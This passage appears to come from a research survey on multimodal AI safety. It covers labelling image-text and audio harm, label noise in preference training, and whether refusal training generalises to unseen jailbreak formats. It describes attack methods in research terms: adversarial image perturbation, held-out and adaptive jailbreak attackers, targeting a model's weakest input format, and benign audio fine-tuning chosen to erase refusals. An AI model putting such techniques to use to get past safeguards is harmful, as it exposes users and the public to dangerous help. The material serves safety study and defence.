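Here f is 1 if an image and a request are risky together and 0 otherwise. The first subscript gives the image and the second the request. Only lifting with the damaged sling is risky, so Δ is (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1. For the bath example, Δ is (0 − 1) − (1 − 0) = −2, as far from zero as it can be. Δ was nonzero in 60 of the sets, zero in 60 and unresolved in three. The even split looks deliberate, so these counts don't measure how common such cases are among real requests.

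### VLSU: people and models grade the same pairs

In *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) at Apple compared people and models on a much larger set of combinations. The set has 8,187 pairs of real images and typed text, covering 15 kinds of harm. Each pair has separate grades of safe, borderline or unsafe for the image, the text and the combination. Borderline content touches on a harmful subject without harmful intent, such as a question about what a product does to rats. Models should answer borderline requests with care.

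The image, the text and their combination each get one of three grades. That gives 27 possible patterns, of which 17 occurred. Some of the others are impossible in practice, because if the text is clearly unsafe, no image can make the combination safe. In one pattern, the image and the text are each safe alone but unsafe together, such as a photograph of a rooftop with the words "I've always wondered what falling feels like".

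A language model proposed search terms for each kind of harm, and the researchers used them to retrieve images. A model then wrote text for each image, aiming for a particular grade. People decided the final grades. One of the researchers graded the images, and 225 trained annotators graded the text and the image-text pairs, with three annotators for most pairs. They graded 2,186 pairs as safe, 3,312 as borderline and 2,689 as unsafe.

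Palaskar and colleagues tested 17 models, all from 2025 or earlier. With borderline pairs counted as safe, the most accurate model, OpenAI's o1, labelled 83.0% of the combinations correctly. Individual annotators matched the majority verdict 94.3% of the time, though this figure is slightly inflated because each annotator's own vote counted toward the majority.

The researchers compared five of the models on each pattern, using all three grades. The models were right about 90% of the time when the image, the text and the combination were all unsafe, but only 20% to 55% of the time when safe parts made an unsafe combination. The second range is rough because that pattern probably contains only about 42 examples. The paper reports 126 pairs of annotators for it, and three annotators make three pairs. With 42 examples, an accuracy near 50% would have a margin of error of about 15 points either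 way, which is far too small to explain the gap between the two patterns.

In 34% of the errors on combinations of image and text, the model had graded both parts correctly when given them separately, so poor image recognition wasn't the only cause. The models' verdicts on combinations also followed their verdicts on the text more closely than those on the image.

Two human annotators agreed 82.5% of the time when safe parts made an unsafe combination, but only 64.5% of the time when a safe image came with unsafe text. They agreed least, at 54.1%, when both parts were borderline and the combination was unsafe. People seem to notice fairly easily when safe parts combine into something harmful, and to disagree mainly about where borderline ends and unsafe begins.

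### What this means for AI feedback

A model supplies the harm labels in Constitutional AI, and models also labelled the data for SPA-VL and SafeGRPO. If the labelling model relies too much on the text, its errors will be concentrated in requests that are harmful only because of how their parts combine. The model being trained also needs the most correction on these requests.

Better instructions may not fix this. Palaskar and colleagues asked five models to assess the image, then the text, then the two together before giving a grade. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.3% to 56.5%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rose from 49.4% to 52.1%. The other three models, which had started higher, each gained or lost about one point.

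Choosing between two answers could be easier than grading a request, because an answer such as "No, the fumes are poisonous" shows the judge what to look for. The results from VLSU therefore don't translate directly into an error rate for preference pairs. Noe, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) report in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* that giving AI judges a reference answer improved their agreement with people, but the judges still had limited success at catching unsafe answers.

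Labelling an answer "safe" can also reward a model that gave a harmless answer only because it failed to recognise the ammonia. Noe and colleagues had people record separately whether each answer showed that the model had recognised the image. In 22.5% of cases, InternVL3 clearly had not recognised it. Their five-point safety scale also gives 3 to a safe but uninformative answer and 5 to a safe and informative one. BeaverTails-V makes this distinction with separate labels for helpfulness and safety.

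### Labels beyond safe and unsafe

A label with only two options doesn't show how uncertain a classification is. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) instead uses disagreement between models to create five levels. Its dataset has 1.5 million training examples, each with a label for an image, a request or an answer. For images, the researchers kept only those on which GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o agreed.

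The researchers used three guard models to label requests and answers. Qwen3Guard can return "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", while GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4 return only "safe" or "unsafe", so there are 12 possible combinations of verdicts. The researchers ran the guards on examples from BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL that already had labels, then grouped combinations with similar shares of examples labelled unsafe.

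| Level | Requests that were unsafe | Answers that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe core (all three guards agree) | 2.7% | 6.6% |
| Safe-leaning, disputed | 21.1% | 29.8% |
| Boundary uncertain | 55.8% | 48.5% |
| Unsafe-leaning, disputed | 84.7% | 76.9% |
| Unsafe core (all three guards agree) | 96.5% | 96.6% |

The shares rise steadily, but the column for requests seems inconsistent with another part of the paper, which lists both source datasets as containing only unsafe requests. That would make every figure in the column 100%.

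The levels measure agreement between guards more than severity, so a mild insult that all three flag goes into the top level. They also work poorly when the harm comes from combining formats. Qwen3Guard accepts only text and would probably label "Can I go over it with this?" safe, which would keep the request out of the top level even if the other two guards flagged it.

Reviewers judged 94.3% of 4,500 items in the dataset correct, but they mainly checked that the image, request and answer belonged together and matched the kind of harm. Annotators also compared pairs of items from different levels, and chose the higher-level item as riskier 61.8% of the time when the levels were adjacent and 80.2% of the time when they were further apart.

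In the hardest check, five annotators assigned levels directly to 600 items. Their most common choice matched the dataset's label only 52.5% of the time, though it was within one level 83.8% of the time. A guard model trained on the dataset agreed with the annotators more often (59.8%) than the labels did, perhaps because training averaged out some random errors. The levels therefore seem more useful for ranking examples, or for choosing which ones people should review, than as exact grades.

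He et al. instead label what the model should do: allow, warn, review or refuse. A request about using bleach followed by ammonia would be labelled "warn", because the user has a legitimate aim and needs a safer way to achieve it. If the text on the bottle were unreadable, the request would be labelled "review", and the model should ask what the bottle contains. Two annotators chose the same action in 85.5% of 27,819 cases.

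### What a transcript leaves out

In a recording, the same words can need different labels depending on who says them, how they sound or what else is audible. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with requests that are harmless when a sober adult makes them in a quiet room, such as how to use a power drill. They changed only the voice or the background, and counted how often models responded to the change by warning the user or refusing.

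| Cue in the recording | People identified the cue | Text models responded to the cue in writing | Gemini 3 Pro responded to the cue in audio | GPT-4o Audio responded to the cue in audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's voice | 98.5% | 92.5% | 39.5% | 0% |
| Angry voice | 91.2% | 88.8% | 16.3% | 0% |
| Slurred speech | 98.0% | 100% | 76.1% | 2.7% |
| Child in the background | 99.0% | 99.5% | 42.5% | 0% |

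The audio models did this badly even when reminded that voices and background sounds might matter. But the most advanced ones could usually identify the cue when the researchers asked about it directly. An AI labeller might therefore do better if it first answered "Is the speaker a child?" and then judged the request with that answer written beside it. For synthetic speech, the developer already knows which voice the software used and can add that information to the text.

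Plain transcripts lose these cues. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) asked models whether children aged about 8 to 11 were over 13. Given transcripts, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o each said yes for more than half of the children. Given 30-second recordings of the same speech, Gemini's error rate was 11.6% and GPT-4o's was 2.5%. Six-second clips were much less reliable, with an error rate of 42.5% for GPT-4o.

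Stewart and colleagues also found that a software library had corrupted their recordings of children aged 5 to 10 before the audio reached Gemini. No error message appeared, and the model still gave confident age estimates for 70 of 84 clips, with an average of 36.8 years, and described mature adult voices. The same fault in an automated labelling program could fill a dataset with wrong labels.

Tone alone can also make speech harmful. *Beyond Content* (Ba, Yi and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset with 16,232 toxic clips, of which 6,728 (41%) are toxic only in their delivery. Someone labelling only the transcripts would have called those clips safe. The share is high partly because GPT-4o wrote harmless sentences specifically for speech software to perform in menacing or sexual voices. In *ToxicTone* (2025), a dataset of Mandarin recordings, annotators marked specific toxic words almost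 8,000 times and a threatening tone only about 560 times.

Background sound can also reverse whether a request counts as harmful, as video game noise does in AOR-Bench. The same sound can be a different word in another language. "Gift" means poison in German, so software that assumes the speech is English could produce a harmless transcript of a dangerous question. Transcription quality also varies by accent. VoxSafeBench automatically rejected recordings whose transcripts had too many errors, which removed 9.2% of clips in African English but at most 5.3% in any variety of Chinese.

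*On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) recommends that annotators judge mainly from the audio. In its labelling project, many samples that seemed ambiguous became clearer when annotators went back to the recording.

### How well labellers agree

Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

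Suppose people label 10 of 100 answers unsafe, and an AI judge flags three of those 10 and passes the other 97 answers. The judge agrees with people on 93 answers even though it misses seven of the 10 unsafe ones. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.876, so κ is only 0.44.

The table compares figures from several projects. Among them, *Safety for Whom?* (Han, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants with first-person video and spoken requests, and *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) covers vision-language models in ten languages.

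| Source | What people or judges labelled | People with each other | AI judges with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palaskar and colleagues | Image and text, three grades | 86.9% | – |
| He and colleagues | Requests and answers, four actions | 85.5%, κ = 0.76 | – |
| Noe and colleagues | Answers about images, five grades | κ = 0.68 | – |
| Pan and colleagues | Answers to requests in 24 forms | κ = 0.84 | 92.2%, κ = 0.82 |
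| Han and colleagues | Answers to video and speech, safe or unsafe | – | 93.8% |
| *Lingua-SafetyBench* | Answers in ten languages | – | 93.4% |

Pan and colleagues used a majority vote of five models as their judge, and it agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other. That is good evidence for using AI judges to score answers. But an answer that gives harmful instructions often looks harmful whatever the picture shows, so this level of agreement may not hold when the harm comes from the combination of inputs. Han and colleagues' judge also did less well at deciding whether a model had understood the harm, with agreement just over 80% on parts of that task.

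Adding a picture can make labellers disagree more. When Noe and colleagues replaced each image with words, agreement (κ) rose from 0.68 to 0.81. The effect did not appear in *Beyond Binary Classification* (2026), in which two teams labelled sexism in social media videos. Members of one team agreed with each other more when they had the full video than when they had only the text (0.81 against 0.69), while members of the other agreed equally well with either (0.67).

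Agreement between annotators also depends on the type of task. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), agreement on malicious image edits averaged only κ = 0.63, because a small change to a picture often doesn't reveal why someone wanted it.

Other people may also disagree with labels that experts agree on. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) found that ratings varied widely between demographic groups even for images on which the experts were unanimous. On violent images, Generation Z raters disagreed with the experts most. A developer who wants one label has to decide whose judgement it should represent.

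### How wrong labels affect preference pairs

Suppose an AI judge labels 10,000 preference pairs. In 9,000 of them, the text or the image alone reveals the harm, and the judge picks the wrong answer 5% of the time. In the other 1,000, the harm comes from the combination of text and image, and the judge is wrong 40% of the time. It makes 450 + 400 = 850 mistakes in total, so 91.5% of the labels are right, but almost half of the mistakes are in a tenth of the data.

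If a share e of similar pairs has the wrong label, and the model can't tell which ones, the average DPO loss is lowest when

β · (shift toward the safe answer) = log((1 − e) / e)

The shift is the term in square brackets in the DPO loss. The table uses the first bottle example, where β is 0.1 and the unsafe answer was initially 148 times as likely as the safe one, a gap of 5 in log-probability.

| Wrong labels | Shift toward the safe answer | Likelier answer after training |
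|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29.4 | Safe, by a huge margin |
| 40% | 4.1 | Unsafe, 2.6 times |
| 50% | 0 | Unsafe, 148 times |
| 60% | −4.1 | Unsafe, about 8,600 times |

With 40% of the labels wrong, most labels still mark the safe answer as better, but training doesn't change the model enough to make the safe answer more likely than the other one. When more than 50% are wrong, training makes the model worse. Real training usually stops before it reaches these values, and the model may also learn something useful from the other 9,000 pairs.

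Adding more AI judges may not help much. If three judges are each wrong 40% of the time, independently, their majority verdict is wrong about 35% of the time (3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³). If they all rely on the text and make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 40% of the time. Judging each pair of responses in both orders, as Zhang and colleagues did for SPA-VL, removes verdicts that change with the order, but not mistakes that a judge makes in both orders.

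People would help more here if they do find it easier to notice harm that comes from the combination. If three people each independently mislabel 10% of the 1,000 pairs, their majority label is wrong on 2.8%, which cuts the mistakes from 400 to 28. At a minute each, the 3,000 judgements take 50 hours.

### Effects on the people who label

Labelling these requests can be unpleasant. Most of the evidence on the effects of such work comes from content moderators, who review harmful posts for online platforms. In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) note that moderators have reported anxiety, depression and symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, including intrusive memories of what they saw.

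In a survey described in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, 28.7% of moderators saw content every day that they found distressing. Compared with those who saw it less often, they scored between 4.5 and 4.7 points higher for psychological distress and between 8.7 and 8.9 points higher for secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering. General wellbeing did not differ significantly. The survey can't prove that the content caused the distress. But moderators who saw such content weekly or monthly scored almost the same as those who saw it less often, so avoiding daily exposure may matter most.

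Red-teamers may carry an additional burden. As *When Testing AI Tests Us* points out, they have to think of ways to make a model produce disturbing material, record how harmful it is and then start again.

VLSU's annotators volunteered for the sensitive work and could skip any item or leave without any effect on their jobs. Apple also limited their daily hours, offered 24-hour support and provided filters that blur images. In mixed requests, blurring can hide the small detail that decides the label, such as the name on a bottle.

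Noe and colleagues left out the 70 requests in the sex-related crimes category because they did not want to ask annotators to view explicit images. If other teams do the same, labels will be scarcest for some of the most serious harms.

A brief search found no comparable measurements for people who label recordings. The work can be slow because annotators can't take in a recording at a glance, as they can a picture. The 11 annotators for *ToxicTone* spent about 900 hours over six weeks, or roughly 80 hours each. Working from transcripts would spare annotators the sound of the abuse, but they couldn't label a threatening tone.

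## Whether training protects against attack formats it did not include

No training set can contain every attack, because users keep finding new ways to make harmful requests. Developers therefore need models to also refuse attacks that were not in the training set. Many papers report that models do this, but they define an "unseen" attack differently.

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse harmful requests written inside images. A tester could try someone else's collection of such images, which would be a new benchmark in a known format. The tester could also split each request between a caption and a photograph, which would be a new format in a known modality, or read the request aloud, which would be a new modality. Finally, the tester could act as an adaptive attacker, who studies the model's answers and keeps changing the request until the model complies.

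Tests on a new benchmark, format or modality usually measure how often a model fails to refuse requests from a fixed list. An adaptive attacker can keep trying and needs only one failure, so a low failure rate on a fixed list is only partly reassuring.

### What earlier experiments left out of training

The table groups results from several experiments by what was in the test but not in training. The last column gives the share of answers that were harmful before and after training.

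| What was new | Training | Test | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Steering vector refined on SIUO (Xiao and colleagues) | VLSBench | 34.1% → 3.2% |
| Format | SPA-VL, with wordy images removed (Zhang and colleagues) | Phrases written in pictures | 22.6% → 0.6% |
| Format | Medical questions answered with refusals (Wang, Guan and colleagues) | FigStep | 100% → 0.2% |
| Modality | Unlearning on typed requests (Chakraborty and colleagues) | Jailbreak in Pieces, with images | 75.7% → 7.5% |
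| Modality | Typed preference pairs (Lee and colleagues) | Requests with images | 95.4% → 90.8% |
| Modality | Typed preference pairs (Pan and colleagues) | Key phrase spoken | 49.8% → 26.8% |
| Modality | SPA-VL, images and text (Pan and colleagues) | Key phrase spoken | 49.8% → 16.9% |

In two tests, refusals carried over almost completely to new image formats. Both tests stated the harm in words, though, so a model that can read may treat them much like typed requests. The results therefore provide little evidence about formats in which no words state the harm.

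Training reduces successful attacks in modalities it did not include by anywhere from almost nothing to nine-tenths. The last row is encouraging for speech, because training on SPA-VL, which contains no audio, cut successful spoken attacks by two-thirds. Training on typed pairs with the same algorithm cut them by less than half. Learning to refuse in two modalities may make refusing in a third easier, or SPA-VL may have better examples.

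Safety training can fail even when the format is familiar. *Safety Mirage* reports that changing only the opening word of a prompt raised a VLGuard-trained model's rate of harmful answers from 0.2% to 25%.

None of the tests in the table used an adaptive attacker.

### Circuit breakers

An experiment from 2024 came closer. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) did not train a model to refuse. They tried to make its internal states useless for producing harmful text, with a loss of this form:

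L = a · max(0, cos(h_old, h_new)) + b · ‖g_old − g_new‖

Here h is the internal state for a harmful example, and g is the state for a harmless one. Both the original model and the new model being trained compute each state. The first part pushes the new model's state for harmful content away from the original model's until the two are unrelated. The second part keeps the state for harmless content unchanged. The numbers a and b set the balance between the two parts.

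Zou and colleagues applied this method to LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, an open vision-language model. They trained it on harmful text and synthetic harmful examples with images, with ordinary image instructions as the harmless examples. They then attacked it with altered images that were not in the training data. A program with access to the model's parameters adjusted each image's pixels, by up to an eighth of their full range, to make a compliant answer more likely. Under this attack, the trained model complied 84% less often than the original. Its scores on two general tests changed by less than one percent.

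Because training included images, this tests a new format but not a new modality. The attack was partly adaptive, since the program computed each image for the model it was attacking. However, it tried to make the model begin its reply by complying, as attacks on ordinary models do, and did not target the circuit breaker. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) later showed how much that can matter by changing a few details of an attack on the input vectors and breaking the text versions of these models every time. Users of a commercial service can't edit input vectors directly, but the result shows that a defence can do well against one attack and fail completely against a better-designed one of the same kind.

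### Learning from private notes about an image

Recent work on harm by combination shows more clearly how gains vary between benchmarks. In *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?*, Deng, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained models on only 1,447 safety examples, each pairing an image with a request. They wanted the models to notice dangerous combinations and still be useful, so they did not train them on finished refusals.

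A chain of AI models first writes a private note about each example. One model describes the image without seeing the request, and another analyses the request without seeing the image. A third combines their findings, and a fourth audits the result. For the photograph of two bottles, the note might record that the labels read "bleach" and "ammonia", that the user plans to mix them, and that advice on proportions would be dangerous. The note must not include guesses about bad motives, a label calling the request unsafe or an instruction to refuse.

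Training then uses two copies of the same model. The teacher receives the image, the request and the note, while the student receives only the image and the request. The student writes one answer. At each token t, both copies compute probabilities for the next token, given what the student has written so far, and the loss is the average difference:

L = (1/T) · Σₜ KL(qₜ ‖ pₜ)

T is the number of tokens in the answer, q the teacher's probabilities and p the student's. Suppose the answer can only open with "No" or "Yes". The teacher, which has the note, gives "No" a probability of 0.9, and the student gives it 0.3. This token contributes 0.9 × log(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.7) = 0.79 to the sum. The contribution falls to zero when the student also reaches 0.9. The student never receives the note, so to match the teacher it has to get the same information from the picture or become more cautious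 about such questions in general.

To discourage that kind of blanket caution, Deng and colleagues required a successful answer to be helpful as well as safe. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored each answer from −3 to 3 for safety and from 0 to 3 for helpfulness. An answer counted as a success only if it scored 3 for safety and at least 2 for helpfulness. Because a safe but unhelpful answer counted as a failure, subtracting these success rates from 100% does not give attack success rates.

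| Test | LLaVA | Gain | Qwen3-VL-4B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIUO and HoliSafe | 40.9% → 44.1% | 3.2 | 43.9% → 53.5% | 9.6 |
| BeaverTails-V | 24.49% → 32.65% | 8.16 | 31.0% → 49.0% | 18.0 |
| MSSBench | 40.0% → 44.0% | 4.0 | 39.0% → 39.0% | 0 |
| MOSSBench (harmless requests) | 30.6% → 34.0% | 3.4 | 29.3% → 37.0% | 7.7 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 12.3% → 12.8% | 0.5 | 30.3% → 34.1% | 3.8 |

SIUO and MSSBench are new benchmarks, but they mostly use the format that the training covered, in which the danger comes from reading the image and the request together. MM-SafetyBench is closer to a new format, since many of its images contain a written harmful phrase. LLaVA gained least there, by 0.5 points. If it was tested on the same 390 requests as Qwen3-VL, that gain amounts to two more good answers.

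Qwen3-VL gained nothing on MSSBench, where the format was familiar, and 3.8 points on MM-SafetyBench, so its results don't fit a pattern in which the method works for known formats and fails for new ones. The gain of 8.16 points on BeaverTails-V is also less precise than the two decimal places imply. With about 200 requests, as in the Qwen3-VL test, the margin of error on a difference of that size is roughly nine points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. The safest reading is that training helped a little in almost every case, by amounts that could not have been predicted from the type of test.

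The content of the notes had a large effect. When Deng and colleagues gave the teacher notes that belonged to other requests, Qwen3-VL scored 43.6% on SIUO and HoliSafe, about the same as before training. When they instead used annotations from an existing dataset, some of which were written assuming hidden bad intentions, success fell from 30.3% to 13.3% on MM-SafetyBench and from 29.3% to 12.6% on the harmless requests in MOSSBench. Safety data can make a model worse on formats and requests that the data doesn't contain.

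The choice of measure can also change which model seems to generalise. A copy of Qwen3-VL trained on VLGuard succeeded on only 0.3% of MM-SafetyBench requests, presumably because it refused nearly all of them without offering anything useful. It would probably have scored very well if measured by attack success rate.

### Attackers kept out of GPT-6 Astra's training

In September 2026, OpenAI tested whether training protected a much larger model, GPT-6 Astra, against attacks the training had not included. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI produced training data using automated attackers, which are models instructed to get past another model's refusals. It then built a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal training, and took half of them from an attacker that had produced none of the training data.

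The table shows how often the new model and its predecessor refused to give unsafe help. OpenAI published only combined totals for the two halves, but we can use them to calculate the model's minimum refusal rate on the held-out half. If the model refused 91.5% of the time overall, it failed 8.5% of the time. If all those failures were in the held-out half, the failure rate there would be 17% and the refusal rate 83%. The last column gives this minimum.

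| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra on the held-out half, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 94.6% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.4% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Cyberattacks | 59.0% | 91.5% | 83.0% |

These limits are high enough to show that Astra did not merely memorise the habits of the attackers it trained against. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is much less informative because the attackers developed their prompts against older GPT models, which were therefore bound to do badly, as OpenAI acknowledges. Nobody had yet searched for prompts that worked on Astra when the set was made.

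OpenAI therefore ran a second test with adaptive attackers, which read the model's replies and change their approach over several turns. OpenAI describes these attackers as held out and quite different from the ones used in training. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. If the attempts are independent and the model withstands each one with probability p, it passes with probability pⁿ. A model that withstands 98% of attempts would pass 82% of the time over ten attempts, but only 36% of the time over 50.

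Astra also did better than earlier models on this test. This is the strongest evidence here that refusal training can carry over to new attackers, but the model was not close to perfect. *GPT 6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the release, describes the worst-case rate as "far from 100%" and predicts that anyone determined to jailbreak the model will succeed.

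OpenAI's account of its jailbreak tests doesn't mention images, so none of this is evidence about them. OpenAI tested images separately, with disallowed requests that combine a picture and text. It had used the same image tests since an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent, and describes no held-out or adaptive attacker for them. Astra generally did better on these tests than GPT-5.6 Sol, apart from a drop on hateful content that was not statistically significant. The results don't show how Astra would respond to someone who keeps changing the picture.

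The same gap appears in outside testing. Ma and colleagues conclude that all the leading models they tested got substantially worse under attack, on both text and images. But GPT-5.2's image score rose under attack, perhaps because the image attacks came from fixed collections and couldn't adapt to the model.

New adversarial images still take longer to make than typed jailbreaks, so developers can train models, and test them against held-out attackers, far more thoroughly with text than with images or audio.

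### The weakest format

Suppose a developer tests a model on five formats, and it refuses 98% of harmful requests in each of four formats and 60% in the fifth. The average refusal rate is (4 × 98 + 60) / 5 = 90.4%, which suggests that 9.6% of harmful requests succeed. But an attacker who can choose the format will use the fifth, where 40% succeed, about four times the rate that the average suggests.

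If format f makes up a share w_f of the test and the model refuses a share r_f of the requests in that format, the reported score is Σ w_f · r_f. An attacker can choose the format with the smallest r_f, whatever its share of the test. The table shows how different improvements affect the reported score and the smallest r_f.

| Improvement | Average refusal | Refusal in the weakest format |
|---|---|---|
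| None | 90.4% | 60% |
| Four strong formats go from 98% to 99.5% | 91.6% | 60% |
| Weak format goes from 60% to 80% | 94.4% | 80% |
| Weak format goes from 60% to 98% | 98.0% | 98% |

Cutting failures by three-quarters in the four strong formats makes no difference to an attacker who knows which format is weak. Without knowing this, an attacker can still send the same request once in each format. If the model fails 2% of the time in each strong format and 40% of the time in the weak one, and the attempts are independent, at least one gets past the model 1 − 0.98⁴ × 0.6 = 45% of the time.

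The average refusal rate is still the right number for estimating harm from people who don't try very hard. If 96% of harmful requests are typed and each of the other formats accounts for 1%, the model refuses 97.6% overall. But a developer who looks only at real traffic would hardly notice the weak format, and one whose test omits it would report 98%.

A model can refuse harmful requests much less reliably in some formats than in others. In Pan and colleagues' tests, MiniCPM-o 2.6 gave harmful answers to 15.6% of typed requests but 78.6% of requests in its worst format. Testing a model on a new benchmark in a known format can't reveal such a weakness. Finding it requires tests in many formats, and even then the model's weakest format may be one that nobody has tried.

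### Harmless audio training that removes refusals

A model can also lose its protection after its developer has finished training it. Companies often fine-tune an open model on their own recordings, for example to answer customers' questions, and have no reason to include harmful requests. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, measured how this kind of fine-tuning affects refusals.

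Researchers trained three open audio models on ordinary spoken questions, such as "When was the polio vaccine developed?" They updated only the language model in each and kept the audio encoder frozen. Before and after this training, they played the models 520 harmful requests from AdvBench in a synthetic voice and used a classifier to count the harmful answers.

Some harmless recordings did much more damage than others. Roh and colleagues converted every recording into a vector and measured how far each harmless vector b was from its nearest harmful one h:

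d(b) = minimum over all h of [1 − cos(b, h)]

They then trained on the quarter of the recordings with the smallest distances. The result depends on what the vectors represent, so they tried several kinds. One captured only the words, one captured mainly the voice and recording conditions, and one came from the model's own encoder.

| Model | Before | Random quarter | Closest in words | Closest in sound | Closest by own encoder |
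|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.62% | 5.38% | 87.12% | 34.62% | 58.08% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69% | 13.85% | 20.19% | 2.88% | 14.81% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% | 5.19% | 9.42% | 23.46% | 30.09% |

Kimi-Audio's rate of harmful answers rose from 4.62% to 87.12% after training that included no harmful examples. When the experiment was repeated with factual questions read in synthetic accents, the rate reached 42.69%. Nothing in the selected recordings indicated the danger, but one encoder placed a question about polio closest to a request about breaking into a corporate network.

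These are the worst cases from a deliberate search, and few companies would pick their recordings this way. But random selection was risky too. Kimi-Audio's rate rose to 32.69% with a random three-quarters of the recordings, although it fell to 2.88% with half of them. This variation suggests that individual figures are unreliable and that a company can't know which result it will get without testing.

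A company that tested only its model's general ability would have found little sign of a safety problem. On a reasoning test, the fine-tuned models lost at most about five points, and Qwen2.5-Omni gained slightly.

Roh and colleagues also ran one of the few recent experiments that compare training on the same content in different modalities. They trained two of the models on transcripts of the recordings closest in wording, then tested them on the same spoken attacks.

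| Model | Before | Trained on recordings | Trained on transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69% | 20.19% | 2.12% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% | 9.42% | 16.35% |

Training Audio Flamingo 3 on the recordings weakened its refusals, while training it on the transcripts strengthened them. For Qwen2.5-Omni, both weakened refusals, and the transcripts weakened them more. Roh and colleagues attribute this to how each model connects audio to its language model. Audio Flamingo 3 has a projector that maps speech to a region far from text, so training on text barely changes how it handles speech. Qwen2.5-Omni, by their account, passes the encoder's output on almost unchanged, so training on text also affects how it handles speech. Two models can't establish that explanation, but their opposite results are a reason to doubt any general rule about which modality carries over to which.

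The researchers computed a refusal direction for each layer of the original model and measured how far the internal states extended along it before and after training. In Audio Flamingo 3, the value near the end of the network dropped from about 186 to 34 after training on a quarter of the recordings, and to 8 after training on three-quarters. Training on transcripts of the same quarter left it almost unchanged. The measurement for Qwen2.5-Omni is much less reliable because that model had complied with only one of the 520 requests, so one side of the comparison that defines its refusal direction is a single example.

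Roh and colleagues conclude that the models still recognise harm but no longer refuse. The frozen encoders don't prove this, because recognition could also take place in the language model, which did change. Better evidence comes from adding a sentence or two telling the model to refuse harmful requests, which could not have restored a lost ability to recognise harm. On the versions Roh and colleagues chose for this test, the instruction cut harmful answers from 65.58% to 0% for Kimi-Audio, from 24.42% to 0% for Audio Flamingo 3, and from 30.09% to 0.58% for Qwen2.5-Omni.

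The instruction may cause over-refusal. Roh and colleagues did not measure this, but Lin and colleagues saw it with a similar instruction. Roh and colleagues' other remedy is to train on the recordings farthest from harmful ones. When the recordings were selected by their words, this brought Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 down to 3.27%, below their starting levels, but Qwen2.5-Omni still rose to 5.19%.

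A third possibility is that models lose these refusals easily because they never specifically learned to refuse spoken requests. Roh and colleagues assume that the models refuse them only because of what they learned from text. If so, a developer might protect the models by including harmful recordings in the original safety training. This would be a new argument for training on audio attacks, but it is untested because the experiment included no model trained this way for comparison.

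### Guard models as a fallback

A separate guard model can stop a harmful answer when the main model fails to refuse, whether because the request came in a new format or because fine-tuning removed the refusal. Fine-tuning the main model doesn't affect the guard. A developer can also retrain the guard without changing the main model, and can use one guard for several models. Checking answers is easier than checking requests in one respect, because most answers are text. Instructions for making a weapon look much the same whether the request was typed, spoken or photographed, so a guard that checks answers may catch harmful ones even when the request came in a format it has never processed.

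Guards can also apply what they learned in one kind of input to another. Wang and colleagues trained a family of guards, SafeAtlas Guard, on their 1.5 million labelled examples, every one of which includes an image. They then tested the guards on four tasks with no images at all. The score is F1, which combines missed harm with false alarms:

F1 = 2 × (harmful items flagged) / (all items flagged + all harmful items)

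If 100 items are harmful and a guard flags 90 items, 80 of them correctly, its F1 is 160/190 = 84%. The table gives averages for SafeAtlas Guard and three other guards.

| Guard | Text only, four tasks | With images, seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SafeAtlas Guard, 8 billion parameters | 83.7% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, text only | 82.5% | – |
| GuardReasoner-VL, 3 billion parameters | 78.8% | 75.6% |
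| Llama Guard 4 | 74.4% | 45.1% |

SafeAtlas Guard slightly outscored Qwen3Guard, a guard built specifically for text. The result is less surprising given SafeAtlas Guard's training. About 1.27 million of its training examples contain a typed request, many with a typed answer too, and Qwen3Guard was one of the three models that labelled them. SafeAtlas Guard also started from Qwen3-VL, which had already learned from enormous amounts of text. The new condition in the test was the lack of a picture, and removing a modality is an easier change than adding one.

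Two details of the scoring also make the result look better than it is. One of the four tasks, on which SafeAtlas Guard scored 100%, contains only harmful prompts, so a guard that flagged everything would also score 100%. Without that task, SafeAtlas Guard averages 78.3% and Qwen3Guard 77.1%. Wang and colleagues also set a separate flagging threshold for each benchmark that came with validation data, whereas an operator facing unknown attacks has to choose one threshold in advance.

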